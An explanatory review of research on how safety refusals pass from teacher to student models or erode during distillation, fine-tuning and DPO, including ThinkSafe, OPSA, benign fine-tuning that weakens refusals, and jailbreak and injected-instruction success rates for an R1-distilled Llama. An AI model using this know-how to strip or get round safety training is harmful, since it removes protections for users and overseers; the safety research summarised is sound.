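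Lee, Park and colleagues tested this with a method called ThinkSafe. They added an instruction to each harmful prompt, telling the student that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, and kept the answers that a safety classifier accepted. They then removed the instruction, as OpenAI did with its policy text for GPT-5, and trained the student on these prompts and answers, along with its own answers to harmless prompts.

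Each model's score is the average of its rates of harmful answers on three tests and its rate of refusing harmless prompts, so a lower score is better. Qwen3-8B started at 19.6%. Training it on its own refusals (ThinkSafe) lowered the score to 4.5%, while training it on SafeChain raised the score to 29.4%. On StrongReject, one of the three tests, the share of harmful answers rose from 4.5% to 39.0% after SafeChain and fell to 0.3% after ThinkSafe. Training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 selected examples produced with a larger teacher model, lowered the overall score only to 15.4%.

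The researchers also measured how predictable the training answers were to the student, Qwen3-1.7B, before training. On average, it gave each token of its own answers a probability of about 65%, compared with about 14% for tokens in STAR-1's answers (converted from the paper's perplexity scores of 1.55 and 7.35). Training on STAR-1's answers therefore moves the student further from its usual way of writing.

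Another model's refusals can still be effective. When Lee, Park and colleagues trained two small models on each other's refusals, the DeepSeek student's score improved by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 when it trained on its own. But the Qwen student lost 22.6 points on reasoning tests. Unfamiliar wording therefore seems more likely to harm a student's other abilities than its ability to learn refusals.

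The student's own wording was also not enough by itself. In another version, the researchers left out the instruction to refuse and kept only the prompts to which the student gave five safe answers out of five, so it was trained to refuse only requests it already refused. Qwen3-8B then scored 21.3%, slightly worse than before training.

### Training on answers as the student writes them

ThinkSafe collects the student's answers once, before training starts. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the student keeps writing new answers during training, and a frozen copy of the original model corrects them token by token. The copy acts as the teacher because it receives an extra instruction, such as one to refuse harmful requests. OPSA, the version that Fu and colleagues developed, trains the student to reduce this quantity, shown here in simplified form:

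$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} D\left(P_{\text{copy}}(\cdot \mid c, q, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here *q* is the prompt, *c* is the extra instruction and *y* is the answer the student has just written. At each token *t*, *D* measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. Suppose the film model's student begins an answer with "Hitchcock's best film is". The instructed copy would have strongly favored "I" as the first word, as in "I don't rate films", so the student gets a large correction there. The correction is small where the two models agree.

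The first few words of a response largely determine whether the model will comply, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives the opening "I can't" no more weight than the polite offer of help that follows it. Fu and colleagues compared an instructed copy with the original model on 500 harmful examples. The two disagreed most in the first 10 tokens, and the disagreement shrank after about 30.

The averages below, over the same five reasoning models, follow from the paper's scores.

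| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| SafeChain: another model's answers | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| ThinkSafe: the student's own answers, collected once | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| OPSA: the student's own answers, on-policy | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

Both methods that use the student's own answers reduced harmful answers far more than SafeChain did, but they also caused more refusals of harmless requests. OPSA preserved nearly all of the students' reasoning ability, but it did not always reduce harmful answers more than ThinkSafe did. Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 1.9% of the time after OPSA and 1.1% after ThinkSafe.

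Much of OPSA's advantage in safety could come from a better instruction rather than from on-policy training. Fu and colleagues tried 30 candidate instructions, chose the one that most often turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, and found that the choice strongly affected the results. Lee, Park and colleagues compared on-policy training with ThinkSafe on Qwen3-0.6B, using the same instruction for both. The safety scores were almost equal, at 28.9% and 29.7%, and on-policy training scored slightly higher on reasoning, at 45.7% against 44.0%.

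Qin and colleagues also tried on-policy training, and their results more strongly support the idea that wording matters. Their student saw a harmful request in a language such as Bengali, while the copy also saw it in English, with an instruction to reason in English first. Llama's failure rate fell from 21.2% to 2.0%, and its knowledge score stayed at 48.2%. When they gave the copy a ready-made refusal instead, the failure rate fell only to 11.6% and the knowledge score dropped to 18.6%. Qwen's knowledge score did not drop in either case.

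A student can also learn to refuse without refusing as broadly as its teacher. In *SafeSteer* (2026), another study of on-policy training, the researchers altered a teacher so that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The students trained with this teacher became safer but did not start refusing harmless requests.

These on-policy methods need the teacher's token probabilities, so a company that buys answers through an API could not easily use them with the vendor's model as teacher. They work here because the teacher is a copy of the student. The student could therefore already recognize a harmful request, and training made it act on that knowledge without a reminder rather than passing on safety from a different model. Lee, Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this existing knowledge and may fail on base models with no safety training.

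Some of Llama's improvement after training on o1-mini's simple refusals may also be release, since a short refusal contains little information about what makes a request dangerous. Inheritance would be easier to demonstrate with a rule that the student did not already know. But *Safety for Whom?* (2026) points out that SafeChain, STAR-1 and ThinkSafe all cover broad categories of harm. They do not test whether a student can learn a rule specific to its teacher, such as the film vendor's rule that bans judging films but allows judging television series.

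## What happens to refusals when the data holds only harmless answers?

In the most common kind of distillation, a company wants its model to get better at an ordinary task, such as reading contracts or solving finance problems. It sends the teacher harmless prompts, which the teacher has no reason to refuse. If the teacher refuses one anyway, the company has good reason to discard the refusal, because it doesn't help the student learn the task. The finished dataset then contains no refusals.

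A dataset of only harmless answers gives the student no information about how its teacher handles harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning penalizes the student only for mispredicting the answers in the training set. If those answers are all plot summaries, training doesn't correct the student for either answering or refusing a request to rank Hitchcock's thrillers. But the weights that training changes to make good plot summaries more likely also produce the student's responses to requests for opinions. The change can therefore affect those responses too, and a student that used to decline such requests may stop declining them.

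### Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) documented this effect early on in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on public collections of harmless instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received a 5.

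| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each collection came with its own standing instructions to the model.

An OpenAI model wrote the answers in Alpaca, but employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly's by hand. Fine-tuning on either dataset weakened refusals, so the effect doesn't require a teacher model. Later work found that refusal weakened in all 21 fine-tunes on Alpaca, which suggests that these two chat models were not unusual.

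Qi and colleagues offer two possible causes. One is catastrophic forgetting, which Zhang and colleagues also suspected in students trained on o1-mini's refusals. The other is a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer balances the two during safety training, and a dataset in which every answer is helpful shifts the balance toward helpfulness. Both models became especially willing to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, perhaps because their original safety training had covered these subjects less thoroughly.

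### A medical student less safe than its teacher

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, report a student that ended up much less safe than its teacher. Inheriting the teacher's level of safety would not explain this, because training would then have moved the student toward that level and no further.

The researchers used Meditron-7B, an open medical model, as the teacher and treated it as if it were available only through an API. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical collections and trained a LLaMA-3 8B student on 25,000 of the answers. They then gave the teacher, the student and an untuned copy of LLaMA-3 8B the same 50 handwritten harmful prompts on medical subjects. LLaMA Guard, an automatic safety classifier, labeled each answer safe or unsafe. A larger test used 5,000 prompts that another language model had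 produced by rewording a set of seed prompts. The 95% intervals below were calculated from the counts.

| Model | Unsafe, 50 prompts | 95% interval | Unsafe, 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, untuned | 46% (23) | 33–60% | 47.7% |
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 66% (33) | 52–78% | 48.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, the student | 86% (43) | 74–93% | 65.3% |

On the handwritten prompts, the student started 20 points from its teacher but moved 40 points, so gap recovered is 200%. Inheriting the teacher's level could explain at most half of the increase.

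The intervals for student and teacher overlap a little, but both models answered the same prompts, so their answers can be compared prompt by prompt. LLaMA Guard labeled their answers differently on 10 prompts. Since the student had 10 more unsafe answers than the teacher, the student's answer must have been the unsafe one on all 10. Two equally safe models would produce a split this one-sided about once in 500 tries.

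The larger test makes the point more clearly. The teacher and the untuned model were almost equally unsafe on it, so inheriting the teacher's level would have changed the student's rate by about a point. The rate rose by 17.6 points. (Rewordings of the same seeds are not 5,000 independent tests, so the extra precision is smaller than it looks.)

The student may not have lost many refusals, because it had few to begin with. The paper calls the untuned LLaMA-3 8B a base model. The model gave substantive answers to 78% of the handwritten prompts before training and 94% afterwards. The share of prompts it declined fell by only 16 points, while the share it answered unsafely rose by 40. Much of that increase seems to have come from more harmful answers to prompts the model was already trying to answer. A base model often wanders off topic, and 25,000 direct answers to medical questions would teach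 it to stay on topic.

This reading depends on the count of substantive answers, which looks unreliable. By that count, Meditron answered 14% of the prompts, yet LLaMA Guard labeled 66% of its replies unsafe. So at least 26 of its 50 replies were labeled unsafe but not counted as substantive. Either the count missed real answers or LLaMA Guard flagged replies that contained little more than a warning.

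Jahan and Sun conclude that the medical skill transferred but the safety didn't. Their evidence that the skill transferred is weak, because they measured how closely the student's answers resembled Meditron's, not whether they were medically correct. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the student's answers were less like Meditron's than the untuned model's were (0.42 against 0.50), and on another they were slightly more like them (0.35 against 0.32).

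The experiment also covers only one student, and its teacher answered two thirds of harmful prompts unsafely. Such a teacher has little safety to pass on, so the result can't show what would happen with a teacher that refuses reliably.

### Chat format and plain text

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* uses teachers with better safeguards. It tests three pairs of chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with the larger model in each pair as the teacher and the smaller as the student. The students were trained on about 11,000 harmless examples from Dolly. The training objective gave equal weight to predicting Dolly's answers and matching the teacher's token probabilities, which an API buyer would rarely have.

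The study focused mainly on prompt format. Chat models normally receive a conversation with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The researchers trained some students with these markers and others on plain text. They also trained some students on Dolly's answers, with no teacher. The table gives unsafe response rates on two collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. Every student was tested in chat format.

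| Student and test | Before training | Teacher, chat format | Teacher, plain text | No teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.0% | 34.9% | 41.7% |
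| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

Distillation in chat format raised all six rates. In three of the six cases, training without a teacher raised the rate slightly more than training with one, so the teacher's outputs were again not necessary for the effect. The clearest exception is Llama on HarmBench, whose rate rose much more with a teacher.

Even there, the student ended up less safe than both its teacher and its own starting point. The same happened in the medical experiment, but this time the teacher refused most harmful requests. The Llama teacher gave unsafe answers to 8.7% of the HarmBench prompts, and to 15.7% after the researchers fine-tuned it on Dolly in chat format. Its student's rate rose from 12.2% to 39.8%.

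The students trained on plain text also lost refusals, although the table makes plain text look much safer. When the researchers repeated SORRY-Bench in plain text, these students' unsafe response rates were 13 to 21 points higher than before training, compared with at most 3 points higher in chat format. Much of the loss seems to have been limited to prompts that looked like the training data. A film model trained this way might still decline to give its opinion of *Vertigo* in a chat window, but give it to a developer who sends the question as bare text.

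The students trained on plain text also improved less at following instructions. Llama's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 19.8 to 24.8 with plain text, compared with 29.0 with chat format. Some of their safety may have survived because the training changed them less.

In another experiment, the teacher used one format and the student the other. No unsafe response rate rose by more than 2.3 points. The researchers conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the damage, because the increases were slightly larger when only the student used chat format. But these increases are much smaller than Gemma's 35-point rise when both used it. The match between the two formats seems to matter more than either format alone. The students may also have learned less from a teacher that used a different format.

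### What changes inside the student

The same study examined whether the students could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the prompt as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

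Earlier work calls *r* the *refusal direction*, because moving a model's internal state along it makes the model more likely to refuse. The researchers computed it before and after distillation and measured the similarity between the two results, where 1 means the direction did not change. They also measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lay along it.

| Student | Similarity, chat format | Similarity, plain text | Separation left, chat format | Separation left, plain text |
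|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.53 | 0.99 | 48% | 96% |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.99 | 70% | 93% |
| Llama | 0.75 | 0.97 | 91% | 102% |

The students trained in chat format still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but less sharply, and the direction that separated them had rotated considerably. This fits the idea that training on harmless answers weakens a student's refusals without erasing its ability to recognize a harmful request.

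In a small test with 40 harmful prompts, the researchers added the original refusal direction to the internal states of the students trained on plain text. Unsafe answers fell from 15% to 5% for Llama, from 7.5% to 0% for Gemma and from 12.5% to 0% for Qwen. The direction therefore seems to influence refusals rather than just correlate with them.

However, changes to the refusal direction can't be the whole explanation. The Llama student trained on plain text kept its refusal direction almost intact, but its unsafe response rate on HarmBench more than doubled. Something between recognizing a harmful request and declining it must also have changed.

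### A Llama trained on R1's reasoning

These students were small, but a much larger one shows a similar loss. DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 on R1's worked solutions. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the resulting model with the original Llama and with R1. The figures below are rates of unsafe answers or successful attacks, and those for the first four tests are 100% minus the study's safety rates.

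| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Student | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 47.1% | 54.0% | 48.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 72.9% | 77.7% | 92.6% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 29.6% | 56.8% | 50.4% |
| Phishing conversations | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 82.1% | 74.6% | 73.9% |
| Instructions inserted by an attacker | 25.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |

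The student was less safe than the original Llama on the first four tests, and on two of them it was also less safe than R1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on reasoning damaged Llama's existing safety training.

The last two rows look more like inheritance. On both, the student closed 92% of the gap to R1, which made it safer on one test and less safe on the other. It may have learned R1's way of working through a prompt. Zhou and colleagues saw cases in which a reasoning model identified a danger in its reasoning and then gave a fairly safe answer. A model that answers immediately has less chance to do this.

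An unsafe response rate doesn't measure how useful the harmful answers are, so a grader model also scored each model's skill at manipulation in the phishing conversations from 0 to 5. Llama scored 1.61, the student 1.96 and R1 2.89, so the student closed 27% of the gap between Llama and R1. The student's harmful answers to the requests in the first row were also more helpful than Llama's. Training on reasoning can thus make a student better at things nobody meant to teach it, even where its willingness to do them hardly changes.

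This comparison is less controlled than the Dolly experiments. DeepSeek has not published the solutions it trained on, so outsiders can't check whether they include refusals. There is also no matching Llama model trained on solutions from another source.

### DeepSeek's censorship and a finance student

All of these students lost refusals or became more dangerous in other ways. Harmless data could in principle also add a teacher's refusals to a student that lacks them. Yu and colleagues looked for this effect in their finance experiment, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash taught GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model.

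The researchers wrote 152 pairs of questions, each matching a subject that is politically sensitive in China with a similar subject elsewhere. One pair matched the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the 1930s. A model that avoids grim history in general would do badly on both questions, while one that follows Chinese censorship would do badly only on the first. Four judge models, each from a different American company, scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The researchers ran DeepSeek's model on their own machines so that no commercial provider's filter could affect its answers.

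On the 76 most political pairs, DeepSeek's gap between the Chinese questions and the matching ones was about 45 points. GPT-OSS-120B's gap on the same pairs was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 points afterwards. Over all 152 pairs, DeepSeek's gap was 32.0 points, while the original GPT-OSS-120B and the two versions trained on finance had gaps between 2.6 and 3.9 points.

The teacher's bias was large and the matched questions were a good control, so a substantial transfer would have been easy to see. But the student had little chance to learn the bias. CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla in the Hacker News discussion *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, said that the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. The method trained the student only on continuations, about 100 tokens long, that followed a correction to its own reasoning. A critic in the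 discussion quoted CTGT's write-up as counting 176 examples in one part of the training and 181 answers in another, compared with the 25,000 that Jahan and Sun used.

Several readers objected that nobody should expect political censorship to spread through finance problems. The founder replied that he had not expected it either, partly because the teacher and student started from different weights, but that people in Washington and in regulated industries were worried about it and needed data. That seems fair, as long as nobody applies the result to every pair of models. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* that harmless data could pass on a weakness from teachers they had altered to refuse less.

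CTGT has a partly indirect commercial interest in this result. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the company does not use Chinese models in the distilled models it sells, but its founder says that fear of inherited censorship has made financial firms hesitant about models based on Chinese releases. Semafor also notes that the test covered one pair of models and excluded general safety prompts. GPT-OSS-120B could have become more willing to answer dangerous requests, as the students trained on Dolly did, and a test about Chinese politics would not have detected it.

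### Would adding refusals have prevented the loss?

Adding refusals to the harmless data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it, which suggests that the absence of refusals was not the only cause. Qi and colleagues mixed refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' collection into Alpaca, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture. With Alpaca alone, the share of answers with the highest harmfulness score rose from 5.5% before training to 31.8% after. It was 21.8% with 250 refusals in the mix, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000.

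Even the best of these mixtures prevented less than half of the increase, and doubling the number of refusals from 500 to 1,000 did not help further. Qi and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 Turbo's original safety training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which a few hundred example refusals may not replace. The harmless answers themselves therefore seem to cause some of the increase.

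The absence of refusals more certainly limits what a student can learn about its teacher's rules. A student trained on the film model's plot summaries has no examples showing that its teacher judges television series but not films. If the student already has a similar rule, the training may weaken it, but the opinions the student then gives would be ones that rule had suppressed rather than ones learned from the teacher.

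This also limits what outsiders can infer from a distilled model that refuses less than its teacher. Its trainer may have collected jailbroken answers, but a large set of harmless ones, such as plot summaries and recipes, could have had the same effect.

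## How does a preference pair teach a model a difference?

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate a whole answer. Training on a preference pair pushes the model toward one answer and away from another. Much of the effect of their shared content cancels out, so the model learns mainly from how the answers differ.

Suppose a trainer wants a model to cite its sources, and one prompt is "Where did Hitchcock film *Vertigo*?" Both answers in the pair begin "Mostly in and around San Francisco". The chosen answer then names a book about the production, while the rejected one adds that tourists still visit the locations. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer would make all of it more likely, including the opening, which the model could probably have written anyway. Preference training on the pair does not favor changing the opening, because any change in its probability affects both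 answers equally.

A single pair might only teach the model to mention that book, or to stop mentioning tourists. Over thousands of pairs on different subjects, these incidental differences average out and the habit of naming a source remains. Any other difference that recurs also remains, whether or not the trainer intended it.

### The DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually requires a separate reward model, which the developer trains to score answers as people would. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed this step by training the language model directly on the pairs. For each pair, DPO tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

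$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[d(y_w)-d(y_l)]\bigr), \qquad d(y)=\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* is the chosen answer and *y_l* is the rejected one (for "winner" and "loser"). *P* is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and *P*₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives to it. The *log-ratio* *d* = log(*P*/*P*₀) is positive if training has made the answer more likely, negative if less likely and zero if its probability has not changed. The number β sets how much a given change counts. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

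The *margin*, β[*d*(*y_w*) − *d*(*y_l*)], measures how far training has moved the model toward the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from a standard model of preferences, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another is σ of the difference between the two rewards. If a model earns as much reward *r* as it can without straying too far from the frozen copy, the reward and the probabilities have this relationship:

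$$r = \beta\,[d(y) + \log Z(x)]$$

*Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which would take far too long to compute. But it is the same for both answers in the pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This makes DPO practical, but it also means the loss contains no term for any answer outside the pair.

### A worked example

Before training, with β = 0.1, both log-ratios are zero, so the margin is 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

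Now suppose that after some training the answer with a source has a log-ratio of +4 and the answer without one has a log-ratio of −16. The margin is 0.1 × (4 − (−16)) = 2.0, and the loss is −log σ(2.0), or 0.127. A log-ratio of +4 means that the whole answer has become about 55 times more likely, but if that increase is spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token is only 2% more likely.

The update to the model's weights shows how a pair differs from a single answer. Training moves the weights in this direction, where *m* is the margin:

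$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,[\nabla d(y_w)-\nabla d(y_l)]$$

Each ∇ term is the change in the weights that would most quickly make that answer more likely. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the first term. DPO subtracts the second, then multiplies the difference by σ(−*m*), which scales each pair's update by how much the model still has to learn from it. In the example, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without such a factor could make a model degenerate.

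The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so very different changes can give the same result:

| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight on further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +4 | −16 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −20 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| −10 | −30 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

In the third row, the model is no more likely to give the answer with a source than before training, and the whole improvement comes from making the other answer less likely. In the last row, the chosen answer is about 22,000 times *less* likely than before training, yet the loss is as low as in the second row.

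### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with three possible answers, A, B and C, which have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A trainer marks B as better than A. Suppose training lowers A to 0.1 and B to 0.2. B is now twice as likely as A, but the model gives answer C, which was never in the data, 70% of the time.

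Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the probability of chosen answers *likelihood displacement*. Each run of their simplest experiments used one prompt, which asked the model to say in one word whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned small models to give the chosen word, then trained them with DPO to prefer it to another. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

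| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

A shift from "Yes" to "yes" does no harm, but training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make it say "Yes". This is because a model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and training on a pair favors words that lie in the direction from the rejected word to the chosen one. As a rough picture, the words could be placed on a scale of negativity, with "Never" at 2, "No" at 1 and "Yes" at −1. The move from "Never" to "No" is down the scale, and "Yes" lies further in the same direction.

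### Training toward refusals that reduced them

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request in the training set, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. DPO instead lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

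The models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Such a pair trains the model to prefer one way of declining to another, such as "No" to "Never". Both refusals can become less likely during this training, and some of the probability they lose can shift to compliant answers.

To find the pairs responsible, the researchers devised a score for how similar two answers look to the model:

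$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

*H_w* is the sum of the model's internal states at each token of the chosen answer, and *H_l* is the same sum for the rejected one. The first term is large when the two sums point in similar directions. On UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection of preference pairs, training on high-scoring pairs made the chosen answers much less likely, while training on low-scoring pairs made them more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this.

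In the safety data, pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the fall, but it raised refusals less. The experiment used two small models and one collection of requests, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but it shows that labeling an answer "chosen" doesn't guarantee that the model will give more answers of that kind.

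### Why DPO still works most of the time

Displacement is common, yet developers have used DPO to build many successful chat models. Im and colleagues found that a few outlier tokens accounted for much of the lost probability. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5 after DPO, but the lowest log-ratio in an answer was typically around −10. One outlier token can therefore make a whole answer thousands of times less likely, even though the model still writes similar answers. A penalty for changing the pair's total probability reduced displacement, mostly by restoring the probability of these outliers, and improved the balance between answer quality and general ability.

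Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the DPO loss. They prove that the loss can also be derived from a training objective that penalizes straying from the frozen copy only on answers in the data. The model that best meets this objective gives every answer in the data, chosen or rejected, at most 37% (1/*e*) of its original probability, provided that some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. This condition is easy to meet when the data has two answers per prompt. In their experiments, a modified loss without this property reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

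The harm depends on how many other answers are acceptable. A question about film history has thousands, so a model that stops giving one can give another. But *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct.

Safety training has a related problem. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO nearly stops raising the probability of a refusal once the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer is wide, because further updates get so little weight. The developer wants the model to refuse reliably, but the loss depends only on how much more likely the refusal has become relative to one particular harmful answer.

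### One model under two prompts

In the early preference datasets, people chose between answers, but trainers can also have a model write pairs that are already labeled. An early step toward this was *context distillation*, which *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes as fine-tuning a model to behave as if it always had a certain prompt. The teacher is the original model with the prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities without the prompt.

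Fine-tuning on the prompt's text would not have the same effect as context distillation. If a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, a model that reads it predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list may teach a model to count, but should not make it predict 64 at the start of a new conversation. According to *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), several groups discovered versions of context distillation independently. OpenAI's refusal training for GPT-5 follows the same principle, since it used a written policy to produce the answers and then removed the policy. So does the method in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), where the student writes the answers, as in OPSA.

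Context distillation gives the student only the behavior to copy, with no contrasting example. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had one model answer each request under two opposed prompts, one encouraging a trait such as helpfulness and the other discouraging it. They marked the answer to the encouraging prompt as chosen without checking it. They then trained a preference model on the pairs and used it for reinforcement learning, because DPO had only just appeared.

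Yang and colleagues compared this method with context distillation on the chosen answers alone, and with having a model write two answers to the same prompt and then judge which was better, which is hard when the two are nearly alike. Human raters gave each pair of competing answers scores that added up to 9, so 4.5 meant a tie. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the training data, the method scored 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness against the judged pairs and 5.73 to 3.27 against context distillation. With data from a 30-billion-parameter model, it nearly tied with the judged pairs (4.51 to 4.49) but still led context distillation (5.72 to 3.28).

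They recommend that the two prompts differ in the intended trait and as little as possible otherwise. A trainer who wants citations might change "with sources" to "without sources" and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Default and jailbroken answers also come from one model under two prompts, but a jailbreak may change much more than one word of the prompt, so the answers can differ in ways unrelated to the suppressed behavior.

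### Strong models against weak ones

Another way to make pairs is to compare answers from different models. For the 2023 dataset UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated answers from a range of models. Hugging Face used pairs from the dataset to train Zephyr, one of the first well-known open chat models built with DPO. Later projects used the same method on a larger scale. For Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, developers collected strong models' answers to 271,000 prompts and spent about $10,000 on having GPT-4o score them.

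The student could be learning from the good answers alone in such data. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether a model can learn from the difference between two mediocre answers. They began with a trait they could count, the number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
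|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning moved the model toward the number of headings in the examples. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the two answers in each pair, far beyond either one, until nearly every word was a heading. A preference pair therefore gives the direction of a change but not how far it should go.

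Geng and colleagues then applied this to general ability. The student was an intermediate version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 57.2 on 11 standard tests. For each prompt, they used a small model's answer as the chosen response and an even smaller model's answer as the rejected one, without using a judge.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's own score | Student after training |
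|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Tülu 3's original data, from strong models | varies | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs did as well as the expensive data. The student began only 0.3 points below the Qwen model whose answers it learned to prefer, so the gap recovered, about 2,000%, would be meaningless here. On a school mathematics test, the student rose from 76.0 to 81.5 after training on the Llama pairs, although the larger Llama scored only 75.7. Simply copying the chosen answers could not explain this gain. Copying may explain more of the gain in harder mathematics from the Qwen pairs, because the 3B Qwen model was far better than the student at those problems.

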